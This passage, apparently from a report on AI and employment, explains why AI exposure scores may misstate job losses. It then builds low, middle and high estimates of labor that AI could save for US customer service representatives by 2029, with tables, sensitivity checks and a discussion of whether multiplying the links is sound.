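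Energy analysts can't measure potential directly either. McKenna and colleagues collected estimates of the world's onshore wind potential that range from 96,000 to 580,000 terawatt-hours a year. But analysts can check their assumptions against the output of working wind farms, while exposure raters often have no similar record. Exposure scores can therefore be too high or too low. Of the 33 AI judges that Lyu and Thompson tested, 29 were stricter than the workers, but Mouchel and colleagues argue that models rating exposure without outside evidence tend to overestimate the time AI would save.

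Finally, job losses are more like coal plant closures than solar output, because they depend on demand as well as on how much the new technology is used. A country can build many solar panels and close few coal plants if demand for electricity grows, and a company can automate many calls and keep its staff if customers call more. This dependence on demand usually makes exposure studies more likely to overstate job losses. The exception is when an employer stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, since jobs then disappear before AI saves any labor.

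### The best arguments on each side

The argument that exposure overstates near-term effects is mostly arithmetic. If w, a and s are each one-half, which is not extreme, an exposure of 90 percent becomes a labor saving of 11 percent. Even observed exposure can be misleading, because a task can pass Anthropic's usage threshold with about 100 queries in its sample, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

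A decline in an exposed job also does not prove that its exposure score was right. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that these jobs were already declining before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot have caused all of their later losses.

The opposing argument starts from the poor record of cautious forecasts. BLS counted 2,814,000 customer service jobs in 2024 and projected a loss of 153,700 by 2034. Its next edition of the projections counted 2,666,000 in 2025, so nearly the whole projected ten-year decline appeared in one year. Counts from different editions may not match exactly, but the government's wage survey shows a similar drop of 130,180 representatives, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald.

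That is evidence against the projection, but not evidence that the exposure score was too low. Exposure would understate the effect only if AI saved more labor than the score implies is possible. The score for customer service leaves hardly any room for that. It is much more plausible for jobs whose 2023 scores are out of date, including those that scored near zero because they involve driving or lifting.

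### An estimate for customer service in 2029

The formula for labor saved, E × w × a × s, can estimate realizable automation for US customer service representatives in 2029. The 2025 figure of 2,666,000 jobs already reflects any effect AI had had by then, so in this estimate *a* counts only the adoption added between 2025 and 2029.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| E: exposed share of hours | 50% | 70% | 90% | Ends from published ratings, middle assumed |
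| w: share of that work worth handing to AI | 40% | 60% | 90% | Assumed |
| a: added share of that work with AI in use | 17% | 35% | 76% | Start assumed, speeds from research |
| s: labor saved where AI is in use | 13% | 40% | 80% | Low from an experiment, others assumed |
| Labor saved by 2029 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 49% | Product of the four |
| Equivalent in 2025 jobs | 12,000 | 157,000 | 1,313,000 | |

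For E, Mouchel and colleagues list scores for customer service representatives from 50 to 88 percent, depending on the rater.

The wide range for w reflects two predictions by the research company Gartner, both listed in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*. Gartner predicts that AI will resolve 80 percent of common customer service issues without human help by 2029, and that by 2030 generative AI will cost more per resolved issue than an offshore worker does. If both come true, AI will be able to do most of the work, but some employers will still find it cheaper to employ people.

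The estimate of a assumes that in 2025 employers used AI for 10 percent of the work worth handing over, and that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. By 2029 adoption reaches 27 percent on the slow path from *Too fast to adjust* and 86 percent on the fast one. The middle value, 45 percent, assumes that AI spreads through this work as fast as it has recently spread among US firms. Subtracting the 10 percent from 2025 gives the values in the table.

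The low value of s comes from the call-center study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using the slightly higher productivity gain of 15 percent that Murugan and colleagues cite. The high value is based on the assumption that AI finishes four-fifths of the work it is given and people do the rest.

The high estimate is more than 100 times the low one. Changing one link at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where the spread comes from:

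| Link changed | Labor saved, low to high |
|---|---:|
| Exposure (E) | 4.2% to 7.6% |
| Share worth handing over (w) | 3.9% to 8.8% |
| Added adoption (a) | 2.9% to 12.8% |
| Labor saved per task (s) | 1.9% to 11.8% |

Adoption and the labor saved per task each move the result by about 10 percentage points, while exposure moves it by about 3, so a perfect exposure score would remove little of the uncertainty in this estimate. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen, which more data could narrow. If call centers published enough data to show that s lies between 30 and 50 percent, the range of results the table lists for s would shrink to 4.4 to 7.4 percent.

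What happens to jobs depends on demand. In the middle case, employment falls 5.9 percent if customers want the same amount of service as in 2025, rises 3.5 percent if they want 10 percent more, and falls 15 percent if they want 10 percent less. The current BLS projection implies a fall of about 2 percent by 2029 if the decline is spread evenly over the projection period, while four more years of decline at the rate of the year to May 2025 would bring a fall of 18 percent.

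Realizable potential is a maximum, so the high column is its closest counterpart. The middle column is more like a tentative forecast.

### Is it sound to multiply the links?

Multiplication gives the right answer if each link describes only the work that passed the link before it. The saving s, for instance, has to be the average on tasks where employers use AI, not on all tasks. Suppose routine questions and complaints each take half of the hours, and all of it is exposed and worth handing over:

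| Task | Share with AI in use | Labor saved where in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine questions | 60% | 80% |
| Complaints | 10% | 10% |

AI saves 24.5 percent of all labor, with 24 percent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) coming from questions and 0.5 percent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) from complaints. Multiplying the average adoption, 35 percent, by the simple average saving, 45 percent, gives 15.8 percent. That is too low because employers adopted AI mostly where it saved the most. The correct s is 70 percent, the average saving weighted by adoption.

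In practice, the figures come from different settings and may not be compatible. The exposure scores cover tasks in one occupation, the middle adoption speed comes from firms in every industry, and the lowest saving comes from a single call center. Exposure scores have a similar problem because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns, they treat the parts of a job as independent.

The estimates for the four links can also be wrong in the same direction. A much better model would expand what AI can do, lower the cost of correcting its mistakes, lead more employers to buy it and save more labor on each task. Suppose each link is equally likely to take its low, middle or high value. If the links vary independently, the chance that all four are high is 1 in 81, and the average labor saving is 8.4 percent. If they always move together, the chance is 1 in 3 and the average is 18.5 percent. The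 middle estimate is 5.9 percent in both cases, so quoting it alone hides a serious risk of a much larger effect.

Some links offset each other, however. Employers are likely to automate the easiest calls first, so the average saving may fall as they extend AI to harder ones. If representatives who lose their jobs accept lower pay elsewhere, fewer of the remaining tasks are worth automating. Customers may ask more questions when automated service is cheap, and poor service can certainly add to the volume because they call back.

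Scenarios are therefore better built from values that make sense together than from all the low values or all the high ones. If AI is excellent but organizations are slow to change, E, w and s are high, a is low, and AI saves 11 percent of the labor by 2029. If employers quickly give nearly everyone an assistant that helps only a little, a is high, s is low, and E and w are in the middle. AI then saves 4 percent of the labor, even though far more of the work involves AI.
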